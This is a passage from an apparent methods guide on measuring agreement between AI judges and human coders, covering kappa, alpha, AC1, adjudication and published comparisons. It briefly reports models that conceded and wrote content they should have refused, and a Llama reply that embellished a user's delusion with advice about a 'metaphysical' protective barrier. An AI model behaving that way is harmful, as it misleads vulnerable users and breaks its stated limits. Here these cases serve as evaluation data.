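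The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided workers agreed with each other only at low to moderate levels, and a suggestion may have pointed some assisted workers to a label they had overlooked. But the human sample is meant to show which labels people would choose themselves, and their agreement with a label they have just read is poor evidence of that.

Earlier research found weaker effects. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), three experts who saw suggestions agreed with the machine slightly more than two who did not, by about 0.1 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. But the assisted experts agreed with the unassisted experts as well as the unassisted experts agreed with each other. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reviews other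 studies that found no considerable bias. It also describes a way bias could arise, in which people first decide whether the suggested label is right and consider alternatives only if they reject it. People who work this way would accept a plausible label even when another fits better.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence and that experts might resist more. Their task was also deliberately ambiguous. Trained coders with a clear codebook would probably shift less, but a team needs some blind labels to know how much less. Blind coding was no slower in this experiment, so there is little reason not to use it.

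Coders should not see the AI's label or which model wrote each answer. Afrasyab concealed both, since a coder with a favourite model might read its answers generously. In a stratified sample, the team should mix the marked and unmarked answers together without showing which stratum each came from. Once a coder has submitted a blind label, the software can show the AI's label and quotation and record whether the coder changes their mind. Only the first label should count in the agreement figures, but the second is useful for finding oversights.

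### Who should code

At least two people should code the same answers, since only agreement between people tests the codebook. A third person makes a majority possible when the first two disagree. If money is short, two people can code part of the sample and one person can code the rest, as long as the team picks the shared part at random.

Training helps people apply the rules consistently, but it can also teach them rules that the AI coder never receives. For that reason, Nakamura and colleagues, who were the three human coders in their own study, did not discuss difficult cases or practise together. They contrast this with an earlier study in which the coders first reconciled their disagreements on 20 texts. People trained that way may agree more with each other and less with an AI that has only the codebook. The invented team can train its coders and still compare them fairly with the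 AI if the coders practise on the pilot answers and the team adds every ruling from those sessions to the codebook before freezing it.

How much expertise coders need depends on the code. Parikh used no specialists, which he considers appropriate for conduct that an ordinary reader can judge, but not for clinical, legal or financial material. Recruiting more coders does not make up for a lack of care. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd coders, who agreed with the three trained coders substantially less than recent AI models did. If the crowd labels had been the reference, the AI coders would have looked worse than they were.

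Even experts can differ enough to change a study's conclusion. Afrasyab deleted part of the user's last message from medical conversations and asked whether the models' answers recognised that information was missing, a judgment close to "admits uncertainty". Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 sampled answers, and one found an appropriate response in 52 percent of them, the other in 70 percent. Four AI judges put the figure between 66 and 84 percent. With only the first clinician, the study would have found all four judges clearly more lenient than the expert, but with only the second, it could have found them roughly in line.

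Afrasyab, the study's author and a physician, was also the third coder, and treats this as a conflict of interest. The conflict matters because the author's label decided the majority whenever the two independent clinicians disagreed. The majority found an appropriate response in 54 percent of answers, close to the stricter clinician's figure. The paper therefore treats the majority as a secondary reference and compares each AI judge with each independent clinician separately. A team that can't recruit enough outsiders can follow this example by publishing every coder's labels and repeating the main comparison without the author's labels.

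### Settling disagreements

Coders will disagree on some answers, and many analyses need a single label for each answer. In adjudication, someone rules on the disagreements, or the coders discuss them until they agree on a label. This can correct mistakes, but the adjudicated labels are no longer independent of one another, and often they are not independent of the AI coder either.

Parikh reports that he and his two student assistants agreed on the fifty transcripts at an alpha of only 0.46 before he ruled on any disagreements. He then compared all three sets of labels with those of his six AI coders and resolved the disagreements using a single set of written rules, accepting 113 marks and rejecting 73. After these rulings, alpha among the three human sets was 0.79.

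The labels became more similar because one person had applied the same rulings to three sets of them, not because anyone had learned to read the transcripts more alike. Parikh says the higher figure largely measures his own consistency. The figure for how well different readers can apply the codebook is still 0.46.

A second circularity concerns the AI coders. Parikh accepted 113 marks, 112 of which had each been proposed by at least three of the six AI coders. His adjudicated labels then served as a reference for those same coders, whose majority matched the labels at a kappa of 0.83. Some of that agreement exists because the AI coders' marks had prompted him to reconsider.

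The AI coders might still have been right, since people overlook things and a rule that makes them look again could make their labels more accurate. Parikh's counter-check offers some evidence for this. He had adjudicated his own labels before the second human coder started, and that coder never saw the AI's marks. Adjudication should not have increased his agreement with this coder if it had only moved his labels closer to the AI's. But their agreement did increase on the two codes to which he had added the most marks, with kappa rising from 0.33 to 0.83 for "empathized" and from 0.26 to 0.80 for "warned".

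According to his published counts, Parikh had at first marked "held and warned" only three times on 47 of the fifty transcripts, although he wrote the codebook. The two students marked it 12 and 11 times, and the AI majority marked it 14 times. He had probably been overlooking warnings that other readers saw, and the AI's marks alerted him to them.

The check covers only two codes and one other reader, whom Parikh had trained. It also can't reveal warnings that all three people and all six AI coders missed, because adjudication started from marks that at least one of them had made. Parikh had three AI models repeat his rulings, and they agreed with him at 0.84 to 0.89, but they had also been coders and may have favored their own earlier marks.

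A team can limit these problems by choosing an adjudicator who has not coded and by hiding which labels came from the AI. The team should also mix in some answers on which everyone agreed, to give the adjudicator a chance to catch shared mistakes. Reported agreement among people should be based on the labels they gave before any ruling. The team can use the adjudicated labels as the reference for the AI coder, noting how many rulings favored the AI's label and what agreement was before the rulings.

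### Answers with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements may have no right answer, although adjudication assumes that each one does. For example, an answer in the invented study might read, "The battle took place in 1314, as far as the records go." One reader might take the last phrase as doubt about the date, and another might take it as a way of naming the source. A careful coder might well consider both readings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within a single person.

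Coders usually have to choose "present" or "absent", which hides the cases where they would accept either label. Suppose a person and an AI coder would both accept either label for some outputs. If the person tends to choose "absent" in these cases and the AI tends to choose "present", they will often disagree even though they would accept the same labels. They can also agree when the person would accept only one label and the AI would accept both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal how often raters considered both labels reasonable, because infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion would produce the same choices.

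Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that choosing an AI judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels could yield one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge their method selected. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, on rating toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models on forced choices but matched human decisions 30 percent less well than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

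These figures depend on an assumption about how often human raters would have accepted a second label. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated that rate, varying it across the range they measured in AI judges. If people see two defensible labels less often than AI judges do, the damage would be smaller, but the logical problem remains whenever that rate is above zero.

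They prefer adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, so that raters never have to pick between two defensible answers. Where that isn't possible, raters can tick every label they consider defensible. If people have already coded a sample by forced choice, it may be enough to collect both kinds of rating on a small part of it. In the simulations, 100 of these paired ratings did almost as well as complete data.

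A clearer rule will remove some of these cases. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying an underspecified codebook raised agreement among people and between people and AI coders. The invented team could decide during the pilot that "as far as the records go" counts as doubt. Cases that surface after the freeze need the "maybe" option, and the team then has to decide how to count them. It might find eight such cases in A's 100 sampled answers and two in B's 100. Counting them as present instead of absent would raise A's rate in the sample by eight percentage points and B's by two. That could reverse a close ranking, so the team should calculate the result both ways.

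## Calculating agreement and reading the result

Each of the 200 sampled answers in the invented study has three labels for "admits uncertainty", one from the AI coder and one from each of the two people. The table compares the AI coder's labels with the first person's for the answers of models A and B combined.

| | AI coder: yes | AI coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
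| First person: no | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 51 | 149 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two labels match, which here is (35 + 144) / 200 = 0.895. Of the 179 matches, 144 are answers that neither coder marked. When a code applies to few answers, two coders can reach high raw agreement just by leaving most answers unmarked.

### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two unrelated sets of labels would produce. The person marked 20 percent of the answers and the AI coder marked 25.5 percent. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would mark 0.20 × 0.255, or 5.1 percent of the answers, and both would leave 0.80 × 0.745, or 59.6 percent, unmarked. Expected agreement is therefore 0.647. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders covered:

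kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.895 − 0.647) / (1 − 0.647) = 0.70

In a sample of 200 answers, the two people both marked 32, the first alone marked 8, the second alone marked 10, and neither marked the other 150. Their raw agreement is 0.91 and their kappa is 0.72. The AI coder's kappa with the first person is 0.70, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.58 to 0.82 if the answers are independent of one another. The AI coder matched the first person about as closely as the second person did, and the sample is too small to distinguish 0.70 from 0.72.

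Several other coefficients use the same formula with a different figure for expected agreement.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Its value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | From each coder's own share of "yes" labels | 0.647 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | From drawing two labels out of all 400 | 0.648 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" labels | 0.351 | 0.84 |
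| PABAK | Always 0.5 for a yes/no code | 0.500 | 0.79 |

Researchers usually write alpha in terms of disagreement. The two coders gave 400 labels in total, 91 "yes" and 309 "no". Two labels drawn at random from these would differ with probability 2 × 91 × 309 / (400 × 399) = 0.352. The coders disagreed on 21 of 200 answers, a rate of 0.105, so alpha is 1 − 0.105 / 0.352 = 0.70.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 on the assumption that coders guess on only some answers. He treated a lopsided split of labels as a sign that they guessed little, so the agreement expected by chance shrinks as a code becomes rare. With Q categories, this expected agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by Q − 1, where p is each category's share of the labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that it never exceeds 0.5.

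PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) ignores how often each label was used. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that expected agreement is not observed directly. It comes from a model of how labels would be distributed without the agreement of interest, so a coefficient of zero means something different under each model.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

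Swapping the two coders would not change any of these coefficients. If the team accepts the first person's labels as the reference, it can also measure what kinds of errors the AI coder makes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the AI coder marks, 35 / 40 = 0.875, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 0.74 to 0.95. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unmarked, 144 / 160 = 0.90.

Youden's J combines the two as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which gives 0.775. A perfect coder scores 1, and a coder that marks cases and non-cases equally often scores 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why J matters when a study compares models. The share of answers that an AI coder marks is

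measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

If the true shares for two models were 30 and 20 percent, this coder would report 33.25 and 25.5 percent. The true difference of 10 points would shrink to 7.75, which is 10 × J. This holds only if the coder is equally sensitive and equally specific for both models.

Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing AI judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges exactly as J does. They reject kappa and alpha for this purpose because these measure consistency with another source of labels, while the aim is accuracy against the truth. That argument is sound when the truth is known, but for a code like "admits uncertainty" the reference is one person's reading, and that person's mistakes can distort J as well as kappa.

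In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 answers violate a policy. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and wrongly marks 133 other answers, while Judge B finds 47 and wrongly marks 69. A scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49), but B scores higher on kappa (0.42 to 0.38). The researchers consider A the better judge. A preserves more of any true difference between models, but its many false marks make its measured shares noisier. If violations were as common in the benchmark as in this example, the two effects would almost cancel, and A and B would be about equally good at detecting a small difference. In a wider simulation with 100,000 scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for raw accuracy. The simulation did not include kappa.

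### Choosing a measure for the data

For two coders, one yes/no code and no missing labels, kappa and alpha will be nearly identical, so either is suitable. With three or more coders, researchers use alpha or Fleiss' kappa, which both average agreement over all pairs of coders. The invented team should not calculate a single alpha from the labels of the AI coder and the two people, because the result would mix agreement between people with agreement between people and the AI.

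Alpha also allows for missing labels. If the second person had coded only 120 of the 200 answers, alpha could still use every pair of labels that exists. Menzner and Leidner warn against recording a missing label as "absent", because that counts an unread answer as a judgment that the code does not apply.

Some codebooks use ordered categories, such as no doubt, mild doubt and strong doubt. Confusing neighbouring categories is then a smaller error than confusing the extremes, and weighted kappa, alpha with an ordinal distance, and AC2 (the weighted form of AC1) all give partial credit for near misses. The choice of weights affects the result. On this scale, a one-step error counts half as much as a two-step error with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators checked AI-extracted legal reasoning, and their labels gave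 a kappa of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

When an answer can receive several codes, it is safest to calculate agreement for each code separately. Menzner and Leidner show how much a single overall figure can depend on codes that nobody used. Three annotators chose from 31 types of bias for each of four news sentences and never used 20 of them. Over all 31 types, an alpha-type coefficient was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.90. Dropping the 20 unused types left the alpha-type coefficient at 0.23 but cut AC1 to 0.65. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but the calculation shows that a team can raise AC1 just by adding categories that never apply.

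### Why kappa falls when a code is rare

Suppose the AI coder has a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.90 at every base rate. Its agreement with the reference labels would then vary as follows.

| True share of answers with the code | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of the coder's marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.900 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.899 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 32% |
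| 20% | 0.895 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.888 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.876 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 99% |

Kappa falls steeply as the base rate approaches 0 or 1, even though raw agreement hardly changes. When nearly all labels are the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, so even a few disagreements lower kappa substantially. At a base rate of 5 percent, expected agreement is 0.825 and the coder's raw agreement is 0.899, so kappa is (0.899 − 0.825) / (1 − 0.825), or about 0.42.

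Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, because a coder with unchanged sensitivity and specificity seems to get worse. However, the last column shows that the coder's "yes" labels do become less reliable when the code is rare. In 1,000 answers with 50 true cases, this coder would find about 44 and wrongly mark 95 others, so two thirds of its "yes" labels would be wrong. At a base rate of 95 percent, the "no" labels become unreliable instead, and only 27 percent of them would be right.

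If one coder gives every answer the same label and the other does not, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is exactly 0 however often the coders agree. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator used only the dominant label. If both coders give every answer the same label, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) therefore reports no kappa for a group of papers that all belonged to one category by design.

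### The dispute over AC1

Some researchers respond by replacing kappa. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), an AI judge coded tactics such as apologies and compliments, several of them very rare. The paper uses AC1 as its main coefficient and reports Fleiss' kappa only for completeness. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports AC1 and PABAK but not kappa. Gwet co-wrote *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which researchers often cite for AC1.

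Other studies rely on kappa or alpha. Norman and colleagues report both for their AI judges, but not AC1. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* sorts 46 models into reliability tiers by alpha. It also cites a test in which GPT-4o matched human coding 96 percent of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.71.

Both sides accept that AC1 is more stable when labels are skewed, but they disagree over whether that is a strength. If a code applies to 10 of 200 answers and a coder never marks it, the coder misses every case, yet raw agreement and AC1 are both 0.95. Kappa and J are both 0. Menzner and Leidner also simulated coders who each marked 20 percent of answers at random. AC1 averaged 0.53, while the alpha-type coefficient stayed near zero. In their example with 31 types of bias, AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83 given how many labels the annotators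 had assigned, which makes the actual 0.90 much less impressive.

In a study by Zhao and colleagues, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of answers were equivalent in content. The study reports 92 percent agreement and an AC1 of 0.918. The annotators agreed on 184 pairs, and both chose "equivalent" for 183 of these, so they agreed on only one exception and disagreed on 16 pairs. The study needed most pairs to be equivalent, and the result supports that, but it gives almost no evidence that the annotators would identify the same exceptions.

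Kappa has its own weakness with rare codes, because a few answers can determine its value. If two coders leave 196 of 200 answers unmarked and each marks two answers that the other does not, raw agreement is 0.98 and kappa is −0.01. If they had both marked the same two of those four answers and still disagreed on the other two, kappa would be 0.66. A low kappa from so few cases may only mean that the sample cannot show whether the coders recognise the code, and a high AC1 would not show that they do.

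For a study that publishes how often a code occurs, kappa is more relevant than AC1, together with sensitivity and the share of marks that are correct. AC1 is useful as a second figure. *Whose Safety?* reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side. Menzner and Leidner cite the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa and so does not fix kappa's problems. They advise choosing the main coefficient in advance, since a team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

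### Where the thresholds come from

Many studies treat an alpha of 0.80 as good agreement and 0.667 as the minimum. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, advised researchers in his textbook *Content Analysis* to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions rather than derived values, and he said the standard should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

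On another common scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary.

In the invented study, alpha is 0.70, which would allow tentative conclusions, but its interval extends from below 0.667 to above 0.80, so the sample does not show which band the coder belongs in. The choice of coefficient can also change the rating. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, counts 0.80 or more as excellent for both kappa and AC1. By that rule, agreement on the same 200 answers is excellent on AC1 but not on kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that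 the two coefficients are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch scale does not suit AC1.

The threshold also does not account for the direction of errors. A hypothetical second coder that missed 11 of the 40 true cases and wrongly marked 10 other answers would make 21 errors, the same number as the AI coder, and its kappa would be slightly lower, at 0.67. But it would report that 19.5 percent of answers admit uncertainty, close to the person's 20 percent, while the AI coder reports 25.5 percent. On these answers, the coder with the lower kappa would give the more accurate published figure, though its errors cancel only because of this base rate.

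A coefficient depends on the material as well as the coder. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.77 on answer pairs from RewardBench and 0.28 on pairs from JudgeBench. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an extreme example with another statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists, its labels gave a coefficient of 0.52. The judge would fail a threshold of 0.667, but the error-free labels also gave 0.52. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied.

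### Intervals when answers share a question

The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume that each answer is separate evidence, which is often untrue of answers to the same question.

In Zhu's study, the judge gave 1,800 verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong. The answers came from only 13 questions, and the errors clustered by question. Zhu's 95 percent interval for the error rate, which allows for this clustering, is 2.6 to 6.9 percent. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval less than half as wide, about 3.7 to 5.7 percent.

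To calculate such an interval, a program randomly draws as many questions as the original sample contains, with replacement, keeps every sampled answer to each question it draws, and calculates kappa. It repeats this about 2,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the kappas. If the team drew its sample from strata, the program should resample within each stratum, as *Whose Safety?* does.

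The interval can widen more when the sample has more answers per question. If models A and B answered the same questions, each question could appear at most twice in the invented sample. Even if the coder's errors on both answers always coincided, the interval would be only about 1.4 times as wide, running from 0.53 to 0.87 instead of 0.58 to 0.82. It could widen much more in a study that puts 13 questions to many models, because each question could appear many times in the sample.

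### What 21 AI judges show about raw agreement

The largest set of results on the gap between raw agreement and kappa comes from Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. One of their three test sets was MT-Bench, in which people had compared two chatbot answers and either picked the better one or declared a tie. The judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, while their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, raw agreement was 0.34 to 0.41 higher than kappa. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

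Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. They say that with three balanced labels and expected agreement of about one third, raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with raw agreement of 0.85, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78, for three balanced labels and 0.70 for two. A kappa of 0.48 would require expected agreement of 0.71, which is possible only if one label dominates. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise expected agreement, but balanced labels minimize it.

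Ties probably explain the rest. The paper's raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie, but its kappa apparently includes them, although this isn't explicit in the paper. Suppose people declared a tie in 19 percent of comparisons, the judge never did, and the two agreed on 85 percent of the others. Agreement over all comparisons would then be 0.69, expected agreement 0.41 and kappa 0.48.

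The original MT-Bench paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports a similar result. GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time when ties were excluded and 66 percent when they were included. With expected agreement of one third, 66 percent gives a kappa of 0.49. The comparison is inexact because the 66 percent figure also includes, as ties, cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

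The other two test sets are a further check because people could not declare ties in either. With two balanced labels, kappa should equal (2 × raw agreement) − 1. All 21 judges are within 5 points of that value on RewardBench and within 9 on JudgeBench, but they are 19 to 25 points below it on MT-Bench. About half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from calculating them on different comparisons, and the other half from the correction for chance.

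Norman and colleagues are still right that raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability, but subtracting 39 points, the average gap on MT-Bench, from other raw agreement figures won't reliably give kappa. For a yes/no code that applies to half the answers, raw agreement of 0.85 means a kappa of about 0.70. For a rare code, kappa could be far lower than 0.48.

A chance-corrected coefficient can also mislead. Qwen 3 8B's high consistency score was an alpha between repeated runs, yet the model strongly preferred one answer position. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with an alpha of 0.988 on MT-Bench and a preference for one position in about 62 percent of verdicts. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 12 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 22 percent of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 19 and 37 percent for Qwen. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as consistent between runs, with an alpha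 of 0.977, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on only 3.5 percent of MT-Bench pairs. Alpha between runs therefore barely distinguishes these three judges, even though they differ clearly in how often a swap changes their verdicts.

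## How AI coders have compared with people

Published comparisons of AI and human coders have found anything from close agreement to almost none. Most used texts that people wrote, such as speeches, tweets and interviews. Their results may not carry over to model outputs, which often include stock disclaimers or touch on every possibility at length. The comparisons that do use model outputs rely on small samples coded by people.

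### Coding the answers of AI models

Parikh compared people and AI coders code by code, on fifty transcripts that he had not used for examples in the codebook. Overall alpha was 0.66 among six AI coders and 0.46 among three people, but agreement varied widely between codes. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the AI majority label and each person's label before adjudication, for nine of the 17 codes.

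| Code | Transcripts the AI majority marked | Parikh | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded and conceded | 6 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Held and defended the fact | 13 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Held and empathized | 22 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Held and provided an alternative | 18 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Held and warned | 15 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Held and cited itself | 8 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
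| Folded and produced | 3 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Held and explained | 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Folded and warned | 2 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

All three people matched the AI majority closely on "folded and conceded", probably because a model that concedes a point usually says so. For "held and warned", agreement depended on the person, so a study with only one human coder could have reported a kappa of 0.80 or 0.34 for the same AI labels. Parikh's low kappa is consistent with the warnings he overlooked on his first reading, but the second student's low kappa has a different cause. On 47 of the transcripts, that student used the code 11 times and the AI majority used it 14 times, but often on different transcripts, which a comparison of the two rates alone would not have shown.

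The last three rows have too few cases to judge agreement. "Folded and produced" means the model wrote the document it should have refused to write. The AI majority found three such transcripts, and the first student marked only one of them. Those two omissions alone lower kappa from 1.00 to 0.48. Fair agreement with any of the three people remains possible on "held and explained", despite its low kappas, because the intervals run from about −0.1 to upper limits between 0.36 and 0.54.

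With "held and cited itself", the code for models that refuse by pointing to their own rules or to being an AI, the problem was instead that the human coders disagreed. Parikh marked it on two transcripts, the first student on six and the second student on none, so the AI coders had no agreed human reading to match. The AI majority marked it on eight. Even against Parikh's adjudicated labels, kappa for this code was only 0.54, compared with 0.87 for "held and warned".

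*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on replies to messages written as if from users with delusions or hallucinations. The researchers adapted 16 such messages from published case descriptions and collected a reply to each from four models. Two people judged all 64 replies on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether a reply validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. The two agreed at a kappa of 0.80 and settled their differences by discussion.

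Over all 448 judgments, kappa with those settled labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini matched the people perfectly on whether a reply left out a referral to professional help, which a reader can check by looking for one. The three judges' majority vote agreed least with the people, at 0.34, on whether a reply embellished the delusion. Llama clearly did so when it suggested a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", to a user who claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack from green shadows, but milder cases leave more room for interpretation.

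An overall kappa can also be higher than the kappa for any single criterion. Suppose one criterion applies to 90 percent of replies and another to 10 percent, and two coders mark replies at random at those rates. Kappa is 0 on each criterion. If a researcher pools the judgments, the coders still agree on 82 percent of them, but expected agreement falls to 50 percent and kappa rises to 0.64, only because both coders mark the common criterion more often than the rare one. The figures for single criteria are therefore more informative than the overall kappa in the psychosis study, although each rests on replies to only 16 messages.

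Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the people in that study had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. The results show how well AI judges can apply clinicians' written criteria as a careful lay reader would, but not whether a clinician would accept the labels.

*Characterizing delusional spirals through human-LLM chat logs* (Moore et al., 2026) uses real conversations instead of scripted ones. Parikh calls it the work closest to his own and describes its AI labels as just below the human floor, the standard that human coders set. Real logs are closer to ordinary use than a fixed script, but they are less suited to comparing models because each model faces different users.

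AI judges may be better at ranking models than at judging single answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models each interpret 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, writing one sentence per excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all 3,560 sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them, with three raters per sentence. The AI ratings followed the broad direction of the human ratings from model to model but differed substantially in size. On single excerpts, the AI ratings erred most on non-literal and nuanced interpretations. Han and colleagues recommend using such ratings to screen out poor models but advise against replacing human judgment with them.

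That study's human sample included only 12 sentences per model, so the agreement about models is uncertain. The AI and the people also used different rubrics. The AI rated qualities such as faithfulness and correctness, while the people rated interpretive accuracy, nuance and coherence, so some of the mismatch may come from the rubrics rather than the AI judge.

### Coding texts that people wrote

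In the broadest recent comparison on human texts, Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three people recode random samples from 14 political science studies. Agreement among the people ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where the people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, which is old and small, agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the people averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

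Models also had trouble with the texts that divided people. In the more reliable studies, the models matched one person's code about 89 percent of the time when the other two people agreed on a text, and 66 percent when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that humans and models are "observationally equivalent" as coders and that much of their disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules. A test of one codebook supports this. After they clarified it, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

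Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed the codebooks from published articles and did the human coding themselves, without training. They note that a trained team would probably agree more, so the models have matched attentive readers rather than expert coders.

An AI coder can also match people on agreement and still produce different results. The AI coder in the invented study would count as equivalent to a person by this standard, but it marks 25.5 percent of the sampled answers, compared with 20 and 21 percent for the two people.

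*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* reports much higher agreement. Two experienced coders each read 150 transcripts and assigned the main need in each to one of nine categories, such as food or physical safety, reaching an alpha of 0.938. Of the 46 model configurations tested, 32 reached at least 0.80 against the final human labels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922. Letting a model reason before it answered raised agreement from 0.61 to 0.82 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.67 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4 mini.

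Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these transcripts in the voice of refugees, because the researchers thought it wrong to reuse real interviews for testing AI. They specified in advance which need each transcript should express, so most of the texts had an intended answer. They tried to make the texts hard by adding competing needs and indirect language, but human agreement of 0.938 suggests that the main need was usually clear. The result shows that current models can apply a good codebook to fairly clear cases, but it is weak evidence of how well they would apply codes like "held and warned".

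The study's breakdown of errors would be useful in other projects too, because alpha does not distinguish between choosing another important need and choosing one that is absent from the transcript. The human coders had rated how prominent every need besides the main one was in each transcript. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the main need in 7.4 percent of its codings, but in 6.6 percent it had picked another need that the speaker presented as important. In 3.6 percent of its codings, GPT-5.4 mini chose a need that did not appear in the transcript.

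### Shared errors among AI coders

AI coders often agree with one another more than people do, but they can do so without being more accurate if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI coders each mislabel 10 percent of answers on a yes/no code. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 1 percent of answers and will agree on 82 percent. If they learned from similar text and misread the same phrases, they might both be wrong on 6 percent and agree on 92 percent. Each coder would still be 90 percent accurate, but the labels they agreed on would be wrong about one time in 15 instead of one time in 80.

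The psychosis study allows a rough check for such overlap. If the errors of two judges are unrelated, the kappa between them should be roughly the product of their kappas with the correct labels. Taking the human consensus as correct gives these figures:

| Pair of judges | Kappa expected with unrelated errors | Kappa observed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Gemini and Kimi | 0.42 | 0.51 |
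| Qwen and Kimi | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Every pair of judges agreed more than they would have if their errors were unrelated. These shared errors also help explain why combining the three judges did not help. If their errors had been unrelated and the criteria had applied about half the time, a majority vote would have reached a kappa of about 0.85 with the people. The actual vote reached 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone.

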